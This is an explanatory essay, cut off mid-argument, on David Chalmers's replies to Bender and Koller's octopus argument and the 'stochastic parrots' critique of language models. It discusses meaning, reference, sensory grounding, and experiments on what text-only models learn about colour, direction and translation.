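# David Chalmers's replies to the octopus argument and the "stochastic parrots" description of language models

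## The octopus argument and the "stochastic parrots" description

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Since about 2018, language models have become so good at answering questions, translating and holding a conversation that many people, including some who build them, describe them as understanding language. The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller objected in a 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (short for "natural language understanding"). They argued that a program that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means, and illustrated this with a story about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable. A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), called language models "stochastic parrots". David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University known mainly for his work on consciousness,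 has answered both papers. Bender and Koller's claim is narrower than many readers suppose, and how well Chalmers's answers work depends on exactly what they claimed.

The dispute started with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, Bender recalls seeing repeated claims that BERT and similar models "understand", followed by "interminable Twitter arguments" and then the octopus paper.

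### Training, form and meaning

The training itself is simple to describe. As Bender (2023), in *ChatGP-why*, explains it, a neural network takes in a sequence of words and puts out a probability for each word in its vocabulary, an estimate of how likely that word is to come next. The training procedure compares the estimate with the word that actually came next and, where the two differ, slightly adjusts the network's weights. (BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap, but it too learns from text alone.)

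Bender and Koller call this material *form*: marks on a page, bytes, movements of the mouth and tongue. Meaning, in their sense, is a relation between form and something outside language. They write it as

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. A pair (*e*, *i*) belongs to M if a speaker can use *e* to convey *i*. Take "It's cold in here". One speaker uses it to report on the temperature, another to get somebody to shut the window, so the sentence appears in at least two pairs. Both intents are about a room, not about words. To understand an expression, on this account, is to recover the intent behind it: given *e* and a context, find *i*.

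They define *conventional* (or "standing") meaning as a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with what stays the same across all its uses. "It's cold in here" has one standing meaning but can serve many intents. A listener uses knowledge of the language to work out the standing meaning, then infers the intent from the situation and a guess about the speaker's state of mind.

Bender and Koller also deny that a text-only learner could pick up C. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long analysis of the paper and the conference discussion around it, points out that the standing meanings in their account also have to be interpreted against some external system, such as the objects the words refer to, before they connect with the world.

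### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who cannot visit or see the islands, taps the cable and listens. O knows no English at first but is superb at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict very accurately how B will reply to A. Bender and Koller make O hyper-intelligent so that any failure can be attributed only to the limits of its data.

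Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. O handles small talk well. In the version on Bender's slides, A remarks on a pretty sunset and O replies that it is reminiscent of lava lamps. O has seen many exchanges like this one, and A expects only a similar reply. So O can converse fluently by using patterns of form, and fluency by itself is poor evidence of understanding.

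Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. O has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. But B used to answer similar messages with praise, so O sends "Cool idea! Great job!" and A is satisfied. The point is that A reads the reply as a friend's opinion of the catapult, a meaning that O didn't put there.

Finally, a bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on how to defend herself. Stock replies no longer work, because a useful answer has to connect the words to actual sticks and an actual bear, and work out how a person could use the sticks against the bear. O cannot do this, so the deception fails.

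Readers have often treated the story as a test with a predicted result and looked for a model that gives good bear advice. Michael argues that this gets the logic backwards. Bender and Koller infer from their thesis that a form-only system would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", rather than inferring the thesis from the failure. Bender wrote in the conference chat that the aim was to show "what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input". A single impressive chatbot transcript therefore does not refute the argument. But Michael also notes that if the behavioural claim is only that *some* test exists which the system would fail, no list of passed tests can refute it.

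The octopus argument also differs from its predecessor, John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for thought, however well the machine behaves. Bender and Koller instead object to what a system has learned from, so their objection would no longer apply if the system had better material.

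In 2023 Bender published a variant that puts the reader in O's position. You are alone in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and food, and someone has removed every document that contains pictures or non-Thai text. Bender asks whether you could learn Thai. You could find recurring strings and guess that they are grammatical particles. You could also look for a book that is obviously a translation of one you know well, which might work, but only because you would be using information from outside the library. Unlike the octopus, you already know a lot about the world and lack only the link between that knowledge and the Thai words. Bender claims that the Thai text alone will not provide that link.

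### Java and GPT-2

Communicative intent is hard to define, and Bender and Koller offer a second example that doesn't rely on it. Suppose someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model gets only the code, without a compiler or sample inputs and outputs, and is then asked to execute a program. Bender and Koller hold that it cannot, because what a Java program does when it runs is not part of its written form.

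Other researchers pointed out to Bender and Koller that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests. But they replied that its designers would have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests, and that it would then have partial grounding in addition to form. Michael makes a good objection to this reply. A model that has to continue the string `assertEquals(f(x),` already faces the problem of working out the value of *f* at *x*. Nobody needs to tell it that unit tests are special, because evaluating the function is part of predicting the next token. If that counts as grounding, then ordinary text contains some grounding, and the line between form and everything else is less clear than the example requires.

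In a small experiment in the paper's appendix, now of historical interest, Bender and Koller gave OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 prompts from the bear story and some simple sums. Bender's slides show one of GPT-2's replies to the plea about having only a stick: "You're not going to get away with this!" GPT-2 got the sums wrong or did not answer them. Bender and Koller said it failed because it did not know what its sentences meant, and that simple arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

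That forecast failed almost immediately. Michael reports that by July 2020 the blogger Gwern Branwen had tried several of the prompts on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy 2024), a short paper on teaching the debate to undergraduates, cites later work in which even small networks learned to add integers. Guerzhoy thinks Bender and Koller underestimated how a learner's built-in preference for some explanations of the data over others can lead it to model whatever the data describe. Their thesis about meaning does not depend on whether a model can do arithmetic. But they had offered arithmetic as a case where lack of meaning would show up as lack of ability, so the failed forecast is a reason to distrust their judgment of what a system can learn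 to do from form alone.

### The argument in steps

Without the illustrations, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, and communicative intents are about things outside language.
2. To learn that relation, a system needs some evidence about the intents as well as the expressions.
3. The training data of a pure language model consist of form alone, and form alone carries no such evidence.
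4. So a pure language model cannot learn meaning from its training.
5. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it, which takes a grasp of the meaning relation. So a pure language model does not come to understand language.

Steps 1 and 5 depend largely on the definitions, so someone who means something else by "understanding" can reject the argument there. The substantive claim, and the one most open to challenge, is that form provides no evidence about anything beyond itself.

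Bender and Koller conclude that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn ...". This claim is about one kind of training data, and it leaves open whether a machine could understand language after some other training. They expected large language models to end up as useful components of a system that does. They say it would help to train on data that contains some trace of intents, such as data from interaction. They think even reading-comprehension datasets help somewhat, because the people who build them mark how one piece of text bears on another. The argument does not cover a model that learns from pictures paired with descriptions.

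Their example of a language learner is the human child. Bender cites research in which children did not learn a language from television or radio alone, and other work linking faster vocabulary growth to joint attention, where child and caregiver attend to the same thing and both know that they do. Once people have learned a language this way, they can use it at a distance, as they do when they read.

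Bender has conceded that a system may not need much of this extra data. In the chat that Michael quotes, she wrote that language has so much structure that a learner with "a toe hold somewhere" could in principle get "a long ways". Michael imagines an octopus that has worked out, from the cable alone, where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what those six words mean. Once it climbs ashore and A demonstrates the six, it can immediately use "lavender" correctly. Michael finds it hard to deny that the octopus learned the word partly underwater. If he is right, a pure language model might have most of what it needs to know what words mean and still understand nothing by Bender and Koller's definition.

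### Stochastic parrots

Most of the 2021 paper is about the energy that large models consume, the biases in text scraped from the web, and the research effort diverted to beating benchmarks. In discussing meaning, Bender and colleagues start from the octopus paper's conclusion and ask why people still find the output of language models so convincing.

Their answer starts with how people talk to each other. Speakers have intents, share common ground and know that they share it, and keep track of what the other person believes and wants. Readers do the same with an author they have never met, forming a partial picture of who wrote the words and what that person takes for granted. They also do this when a machine produced the text. They conclude that coherence is "in the eye of the beholder", and that if one side of an exchange has no meaning to convey, the other side's sense of having understood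 it is an illusion.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after automatic translation turned his Facebook greeting, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The man had meant something by his post, and readers took the fluent mistranslation for his words. Text that a language model generates from scratch has no such author, and nobody is accountable for whether it is true.

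Bender and colleagues end this discussion by describing a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) People soon began using the phrase on social media independently of the paper, and Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots*, has followed that use from the start.

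"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" goes further than the octopus paper. It claims that generated text is not grounded in communicative intent, in any model of the reader's state of mind, or in "any model of the world", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine is unable to do so. That is a fair reason to deny that the system has intents or keeps a reader in mind, but a much weaker reason to deny that it has a model of the world, because a network might build one simply as a means of predicting text. To find out whether any network has done so, we would have to study its internal workings rather than definitions of meaning.

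Chalmers's replies span four years. He wrote about GPT-3 for a forum on the philosophy site Daily Nous in July 2020 and spoke at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in November 2022. On 6 January 2023 he gave a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He names the octopus and "stochastic parrots" papers in the slides, *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), and he published the text as *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024). He also took part in a debate at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness on 24 March 2023, wrote an article for Boston Review in August 2023, and gave a talk in Montreal in June 2024.

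## Chalmers's first reply: thought and reference without senses

Whether a being without senses could think is a very old question. Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume tied human thought to the senses, while Plato and Descartes held that the intellect can work without them. In his presidential address, Chalmers argues that many critics of language models rely on the first of these views, and he puts their reasoning like this:

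1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

He counts Bender and Koller among these critics, along with the psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, who hold that perception and action must ground the meanings of words. The argument fits Lake and Murphy better, because Bender and Koller complain that form gives a learner no evidence of what speakers intend, and neither premise is about intents. Bender and Koller even accept that some kinds of extra text would help a model, although extra text gives it no new senses. Refuting this argument would therefore not refute the octopus argument.

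A defender of language models can attack either premise. Against the first, one can say that incoming text is itself a sense. Chalmers picks out three features of ordinary senses: they take in input from outside, they come with a kind of experience, and they represent things in an analog, picture-like way. He counts anything with even one of these features as a sense. By that generous standard a language model has a sense and the first premise is false. By a stricter standard the first premise may survive, and then everything depends on the second, which is where he spends most of his effort. (One could also accept the conclusion for pure language models and exempt multimodal ones, which process images or sound as well.)

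### Pure thinkers

The second premise is that anything that thinks must be able to sense or have been able to earlier. This covers every possible thinker, so one possible counterexample refutes it. Chalmers calls his counterexample a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. Aristotle and Aquinas would not have objected, since they tied only human thought to the senses and believed that angels think without them.

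The nearest thing to a pure thinker in the history of philosophy is the "floating man" of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. Avicenna imagined a man created fully grown in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so that they don't touch. He said this man would still affirm that he exists. The example isn't perfect, because the man could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers also doubts that there has ever been a human pure thinker, and expects that a person born with no working senses would never learn to think. He therefore asks us to imagine an AI system with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

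We seem able to conceive of a system that thinks without senses. Chalmers holds that what we can conceive of is possible unless something defeats the inference. Water without hydrogen, for example, seems conceivable until one learns that water is H₂O. Thinking may likewise have a hidden essence, an underlying state that all real thinking involves and that requires senses. If so, the imagined system would only be "schminking", his word for something that looks like thinking but lacks the essence.

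Chalmers considers five views that might rule out a pure thinker and gives the same reply to each. Some psychologists and philosophers hold that sensory experience partly makes up all our concepts, even mathematical ones. Externalists hold that what we think depends partly on our surroundings. Others hold that thinking extends into the tools we use, that it involves the body, or that it involves motor action. Chalmers finds each view plausible for *some* thought, but it would have to hold for *all* thought to rule out pure thinkers. Sensory material may well be part of the concept *red*, but it is much harder to believe that it must be part of the concept *two*. Evidence about human concepts also does little to rule out other kinds of thinker. Even Lawrence Barsalou, a leading defender of the sensory view, allows that AI systems might have concepts without a sensory basis.

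The first step is the most open to attack. Someone who thinks that thought needs senses can reply that we have only imagined a machine manipulating number symbols and have supplied the thinking ourselves, much as A supplied the meaning of the octopus's messages. Under Chalmers's principle, that person must explain what the machine is missing, but a reader who distrusts arguments from conceivability has no reason to accept this burden. Chalmers admits that his arguments are "far from conclusive", though it is hard to say what seeing or touching would add to thinking about arithmetic.

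A pure thinker could think about more than numbers. With concepts such as *I*, *think*, *exist* and *cause*, it could think "I think, therefore I am", or wonder whether something outside it causes its thoughts. It could entertain scientific hypotheses if they were purely structural, for example that there are quantities *q*, *r* and *s* that obey a certain law. If it could also observe its own thoughts, it might develop a small science of them.

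A pure thinker could not fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *painful*, and it could not know how to ride a bicycle. Chalmers compares it to Mary, the colour scientist in a thought experiment, who knows all the physical facts about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Mary knows how red relates to the other colours but not what it is like to see it. A pure thinker could likewise have a mathematical conception of space, though perhaps not the one we get from looking around.

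### Colour and direction in text-only models

Language models at least have text, and people write a great deal about colours and directions. Chalmers cites experiments as evidence that a model trained on such text ends up with a representation "near-isomorphic" to that of a multimodal model (almost identical in structure), but the experiments support a weaker claim.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether colour words with similar internal representations in language models name colours that look alike. They used 330 colour chips, each with 51 naming judgements in American English, and placed them in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They then took the representations of the 18 most common colour words from BERT and two similar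 models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. When the words appeared in ordinary sentences, the best rank correlations were 0.26 for BERT and 0.25 for ELECTRA, where 1 would be a perfect match. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the colours.

In a second test, Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the words' representations to the colour coordinates. They scored the map by how much more of the variation it explained than a map fitted to scrambled pairs. BERT reached 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78, but simple counts of which words occur near each other reached 0.70 to 0.72. So text carries information about how colours look, and these counts capture much of it.

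Patel and Pavlick asked instead whether a model could apply its words to a world after seeing a few examples, in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They wrote out small grids of 0s with a single 1 and labelled each grid by where the 1 stood, such as "north" or "left". For colours, they paired names with RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue as numbers. The model saw labels from one part of the range, such as north and east, then had to supply labels it had not seen, such as south and west.

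A model might simply have memorised colour codes from the web. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick repeated the test in rotated worlds, where every label moves but the relations between labels stay the same. (For pairs such as left and right, they swapped the two.) They also used scrambled worlds that keep no relations at all. A model that relies on relations should do about as well after rotation and badly after scrambling, and GPT-3 did:

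| Unseen labels | Original world | Rotated | Scrambled | Guessing within the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

The much smaller GPT-2 models did no better than guessing on compass directions. The scoring was lenient, counting "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". That may be why GPT-3 still got 11% in the scrambled colour world, and it makes 11% a fairer baseline than zero. These are modest accuracies from an old model, but the rotation control convincingly shows that GPT-3 had learned from text how north relates to south and could use that relation in a world where "north" pointed east.

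Neither experiment compared a text-only model with a multimodal one. Newer work also suggests that "near-isomorphic" is too strong, at least for colour. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) measured how well five text-only models matched CIELAB at every layer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For samples of 122 English colour descriptions, the match peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 in the early layers and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 at the last. Descriptions with a basic colour word, like "bright red", peaked at 0.31 to 0.41, while others, like "dull teal", peaked at only 0.07 to 0.10. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how languages name colours more than how colours look. Even so, a simple classifier using the sixth layer of one model, Mistral-7B, could tell warm colours from cool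 ones 96.7% of the time. The models are small by 2026 standards, so larger ones may do better.

*Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) describes a study by Xu and colleagues that went well beyond colour. Four models rated about 4,000 words, and the researchers compared the ratings with people's. The models agreed with people most on features such as how pleasant or abstract a word is, less on sensory features, and least on features related to moving the body. This is roughly what one would expect from Chalmers's remarks about *red* and bicycles. On features related to vision, GPT-4 and Gemini, whose training included images, came closer to people's ratings than the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM.

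This result seems to conflict with another of Chalmers's suggestions, but doesn't refute it. He noted that GPT-4 did about equally well on standard exams with and without image training, and argued that training on images shouldn't improve a powerful enough model's performance on text tasks if it could get the same information as text. Rating words is a text task, and the models trained on images did better at it. But those models were also newer, and nobody held the information constant.

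### Reference by deference

The pure thinker also could not think about Barack Obama himself, because that arguably requires some causal connection to him. At most it could think of "the person with such-and-such characteristics". Chalmers therefore introduces the *pure thinker/talker*, a pure thinker that can also understand and produce language but has no other senses. If it were told that Obama was US president from 2009 to 2017 and comes from Hawaii, it could begin to use his name and think about him. Most of us came to think about Obama in much the same way, by reading or hearing about him. The community that uses the name supplies the causal connection, because the name's history leads back to Obama. The same goes for "water". The thinker/talker could also use "red" by deferring to people who see colours and use the word knowledgeably, but it would only partly understand the word.

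Chalmers adds a version of Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ. In his version, one of two physically identical thinker/talkers is on Earth and the other is on Twin Earth. They process the same strings in the same way, but "water" refers to H₂O for the first and XYZ for the second, so nothing inside them explains the difference. If language models can refer at all, Chalmers sees no obvious reason why their words should not work like this too.

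This reply leaves a large gap as an answer to Bender and Koller, because the thinker/talker understands language by definition, and they say a system cannot learn to understand language from form. The Obama example is about what a being could learn if it already understood "president" and "Hawaii". Chalmers says that he is not claiming language models are thinker/talkers, and that he has rebutted only the argument from sensory grounding. He lists communicative intent and "stochastic parrots" among the objections that "require separate treatment". If thinker/talkers are possible, a lack of senses beyond language does not by itself prevent understanding, but a lack of evidence about what words mean still might.

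Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend the view that a language model's words can refer, without assuming that the model understands anything. Suppose that ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing. Now suppose that Luke reads the same sentence in a bad article and texts it to you. He has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is wrong (Kurt Gödel proved the theorem). The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. The text that goes into a language model also has that history, whether or not the model has any access to it.

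The question for Mandelkern and Linzen is therefore whether a language model belongs to the speech community, and they leave it open. They also point out that Bender and Koller are mainly concerned with whether a model can *learn* how forms relate to meanings, which is different from whether its words refer. The octopus got the word "coconut" over the cable from people who use it for coconuts, so on this view the word might well refer to coconuts in the octopus's messages too. But the octopus still could not pick out a coconut from a heap of stones. Reference of this kind requires so little that Bender and Koller could concede it and keep their argument.

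### Intentions and derived meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) would not concede even that much. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words have literal meaning only if someone produces them with suitable intentions, and that language models have none. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that Sita said something false, even though her hearers would naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. So her intention at least helped to determine what "bat" meant.

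Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that deference needs intentions too. Saul Kripke, who helped found the view that Mandelkern and Linzen rely on, held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you aren't deferring to anybody. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary but think it could be very slight, like one a small child has but can't describe. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be implicit but deny that a language model has even that. They argue that training teaches a model to predict tokens (the short pieces of text it works with), so any intentions it has are about tokens. On their account, readers give the output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, which is close to what Bender and colleagues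 had said about coherence.

Their claim about intentions is more convincing than their account of the models. They argue, for example, that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the animal or the cricket bat. This is true of the vector that enters the network, but later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, and Patel and Pavlick cite earlier work that found word senses in models' learned representations. This removes one of the reasons for thinking that a model couldn't intend anything, though it doesn't establish that a model does.

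Lederman and Mahowald (2024) take a position in between in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They point out that a photocopier's copies mean something even though the photocopier has no intentions, and they argue that new text can inherit meaning too. For example, a program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Plato" produces a false but meaningful sentence. On their account, a language model's new text can inherit meaning in this way if the model is sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible.

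Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an imaginary language, English*, that has the grammar of English but very different meanings. They argue that a model trained on English* text with the same statistics as English text would plausibly end up with the same weights as a model trained on English, and conclude that models are not sensitive to intelligibility at all. Someone who accepts the Twin Earth case can grant that the weights would be the same and still say that the words refer to different things, because in that case two internally identical speakers refer to different things. But if Lederman and Mahowald are right, meaningful output is not evidence that a system understands it, since a photocopier's output is also meaningful.

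### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning does not require reference, because a concept gets its meaning mainly from its role among other concepts. For example, a "postage stamp" is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. You could recognise a stamp made of clear glass, or one that exists only online, even if you had never considered such a thing. Words like "justice" have no discernible referent. On this view, reference is one optional part of a word's role. The octopus lacks that part for "coconut" and doesn't know what a coconut looks like, but it has other parts of the word's role.

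Piantadosi and Hill, however, wrongly take Bender and Koller to assume that reference determines meaning. Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intents, and a speaker can intend to say something about justice. Chalmers agrees with Piantadosi and Hill that structural concepts get their content largely from their role in thinking, but unlike them, he insists that a pure thinker's thoughts are true or false of the world, and that a thinker/talker can refer to things in it.

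Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that roles alone don't determine what something means. A model may use "and" exactly as logic requires, but an electrical switch can follow the same pattern with "high voltage" and "low voltage" in place of "true" and "false". The pattern amounts to the concept *and* only if the items it joins are already claims that can be true or false.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has raised a related worry since 1990, when he gave the name *symbol grounding problem* to the question of how the symbols in a computer come to mean anything. In *Language writ large* (Harnad 2025), he accepts that people can learn new words through other words, which he calls indirect grounding, but he holds that this depends on direct grounding through the senses and action. Definitions are circular, so a learner who knows no words cannot start with them. The thinker/talker learns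 "Obama" from "president" and "Hawaii", but it must know some words before it can learn others this way. Chalmers can answer that the first concepts might be structural ones such as *cause* and *exist*, which on his account need no senses. He would then have to explain how a system that starts with text alone could work out which words express them.

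## Chalmers's second reply: what can be inferred from text

In the slides for his January 2023 address, under the heading "The Poverty of Text", Chalmers answers Bender and Koller's objection that form gives a learner no evidence of meaning. The later published version omits this reply, except for a remark that a pure thinker/talker could find patterns in its inputs and form theories about the world that produces them. The slides give each argument only a line or two and omit some of the steps.

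### Ultra-radical interpretation

In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine asked how a linguist could translate an unknown language using only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings. He called this *radical translation*. Donald Davidson and David Lewis later asked about *radical interpretation*, working out what people's utterances mean from much the same evidence. Chalmers removes the behaviour and surroundings. His *ultra-radical interpretation* is working out the meaning of text by unknown speakers in an unknown language from the text alone, and *ultra-radical translation* is putting such text into your own language. The reader shut in Bender's Thai library faces the translation task, but the octopus faces the interpretation task because it has no language of its own to translate into.

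Chalmers then separates two questions. The first is whether a text settles what it means, so that only one meaning is possible. He says that it doesn't, and that text "hugely underdetermines" meaning. The second is whether the text is evidence about its meaning, even if that evidence could mislead. He is optimistic about this, because a hypothesis about what the words mean, together with a hypothesis about the world, may explain the patterns in the text. He compares this with our knowledge of the external world. Seeming to see a table doesn't logically guarantee that there is one, but a table would explain the experience, and most people think that is reason enough to believe in it.

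Chalmers attacks the claim that form is no evidence of meaning at all. Bender and Koller's thesis needs this claim. Showing that form doesn't settle meaning wouldn't be enough, because hardly any learning relies on conclusive evidence. A child who hears "dog" as a dog runs past, for example, could take the word to mean "running" or "tail".

### Translation without paired texts

Chalmers begins by claiming that language models have already solved ultra-radical translation between human languages. Given enough text in each of two languages, he says, a model can translate well even if its training never pairs a text with its translation. The research supports only part of this claim.

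Researchers can build a translator without paired texts. *Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Monolingual Corpora Only* (2026) describes the usual method, which places the words of both languages in a shared space of representations and then trains the system on its own translations. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025), which applies the method to a communication system that isn't a human language, explains the second step. The system translates a sentence into the other language and back, and should end up with the original sentence.

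Large language models are harder to judge because their training text comes largely from the web, which contains many translations. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) examined the 780 billion tokens used to train Google's PaLM, one of the models that Chalmers lists, and found more than 30 million translation pairs between English and 44 other languages. PaLM's translation skill therefore doesn't show what a model can learn from unpaired text.

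Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the claim in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on English text plus French, German or Spanish text. Some models were trained on all the text, and others on the same text without the documents that mixed two languages, which made up only about 2% of the total. Removing these documents lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100. Putting back only the documents that contained translations raised the score to 20.2, while putting back only those that switched between languages raised it to 12.4. Each test prompt included five example translations, so even the models trained without bilingual documents saw a little paired text.

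These models hadn't lost everything. Given "He's a hero to his kids and his wife", one of them wrote in German that he was a hero to his family and his wife, which keeps the gist and loses a word. Scores for answering questions across languages fell by about 10%, and those for understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, found something similar for English and Finnish, which are very different languages. They made translated sentences 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training text, and all four models ended up representing English and Finnish in about equally similar ways. (The 0% model had no translations added, but ordinary web text may have contained some.)

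So "solved" is too strong for language models. Paired text still makes a large difference, and researchers are working out how best to use it. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) found that a model given all its paired text early in training completely lost the ability to translate once that text ran out. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) improved translation by first training on documents joined to their translations, then training as usual. But a model also learns a good deal from unpaired text about how two languages correspond, presumably in part because their speakers talk about much the same things.

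But even perfect translation would not show that a model had learned what words mean. You can learn what a Finnish sentence means from its English translation only because you understand English. An octopus listening to one cable in Finnish and another in English might match "kookospähkinä" with "coconut" without knowing what either word refers to.

### Four stations on the subway

Chalmers's example of interpretation is a huge body of questions and answers about the New York subway. In his sample, someone asks how to get from 8th St/NYU to City Hall and learns that it is three stops downtown. He says that a sophisticated model would naturally form hypotheses about the subway's structure, and about the words, from data like this. Four stations are enough to show how that could work. Suppose that the text gives these directions:

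| From | To | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8th St | City Hall | three stops downtown |
| 8th St | Prince St | one stop downtown |
| Canal St | City Hall | one stop downtown |
| City Hall | Prince St | two stops uptown |

The learner guesses that the answers describe steps along a line and that "uptown" reverses "downtown". If 8th St is at 0 and downtown is positive, then Prince St is at 1, Canal St at 2 and City Hall at 3. The last answer provides a check, because two steps back from 3 is 1, where Prince St already is. The learner can now answer questions that never came up in the text, such as where Prince St is relative to Canal St (one stop uptown).

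The inference doesn't even require knowing what the number words mean. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the unknown distances that "one", "two" and "three" stand for. The four answers give *c* = *a* + *b*. If the text also includes the fact that Canal St is one stop downtown from Prince St, then *b* = 2*a* and *c* = 3*a*.

Four names can go along a line in 24 orders, and the text rules out all but the correct order and its mirror image. If Prince St and Canal St changed places, for instance, Prince St would be two stops from 8th St and the second answer would be false. In the mirror image, "8th St" names the real City Hall, "Prince St" names the real Canal St, the other two names are swapped in the same way, and "downtown" means north. Every answer in the table is still true. More directions of this kind wouldn't rule out the mirror image, because they would be true under that reading too. The text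 is also consistent with the names belonging to four floors of a building instead of subway stations, with "downtown" meaning down.

The real network has many branches, so a full set of directions would leave far fewer ways to swap stations. Chalmers probably means this when he says that a structural analysis of meaning will help to reduce the underdetermination. But no amount of such text would rule out another set of things related in the same pattern.

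Chalmers says that a language model can infer a *world model* and a *meaning model* from text. The world model represents things and their relations, in this case four places in a row. The meaning model assigns words to parts of that structure. For example, "Prince St" denotes the second place, and "downtown" denotes the direction from the first place to the last. A sentence is true if the things it names have the properties or relations it attributes to them.

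The example refutes the claim that form is no evidence of anything beyond itself, at least for a learner that can come up with hypotheses about lines and steps. Bender and Koller are still right that something is missing, because the learner can't work out from any number of these directions which real platform is Prince St. But very little extra evidence would be enough. A learner taken to the real 8th St and told its name could place all four stations, because on this short line the other three all lie in one direction. This is the "toe hold" that Bender conceded could take a learner a long way. Bender and Koller can still claim that text alone leaves a gap that something else has to close, but this is much weaker than saying that a text-only system has no way at all to learn meaning.

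Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intents, so they could reply that a map of the subway isn't an intent. But text also contains clues to intents. If people often answer "It's cold in here" with "Sorry, I'll close the window", that is evidence of what the first speaker wanted.

### From predicting text to modelling the world

Even if text contains all this evidence, a language model might not use it. Bender and colleagues, who describe language models as "stochastic parrots", deny that the output of these systems is grounded in any model of the world. Chalmers first replied in the slides of his November 2022 talk, *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (Chalmers, 2022), and he gives the fullest version of his reply in the article of the same name (Chalmers, 2023).

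Chalmers distinguishes a system's training from what the trained system does. Training a language model consists of reducing its errors in predicting text, but this may require all kinds of processes other than matching strings. He compares this to evolution, in which natural selection favours only fitness but has produced animals that see and fly. Saying that a hawk merely maximises fitness would leave out most of what it can do.

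In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) call this kind of mistake the "just an X" fallacy. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, for example, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. They take their examples mainly from journalists, bloggers and some scholars. Bender and colleagues avoid the simplest form of the fallacy because they give a reason, though a weak one, for denying that language models have world models.

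The comparison with evolution shows only that world models *could* arise. Natural selection also produced grass, which does very well without eyes. Chalmers therefore adds an argument that they should be expected:

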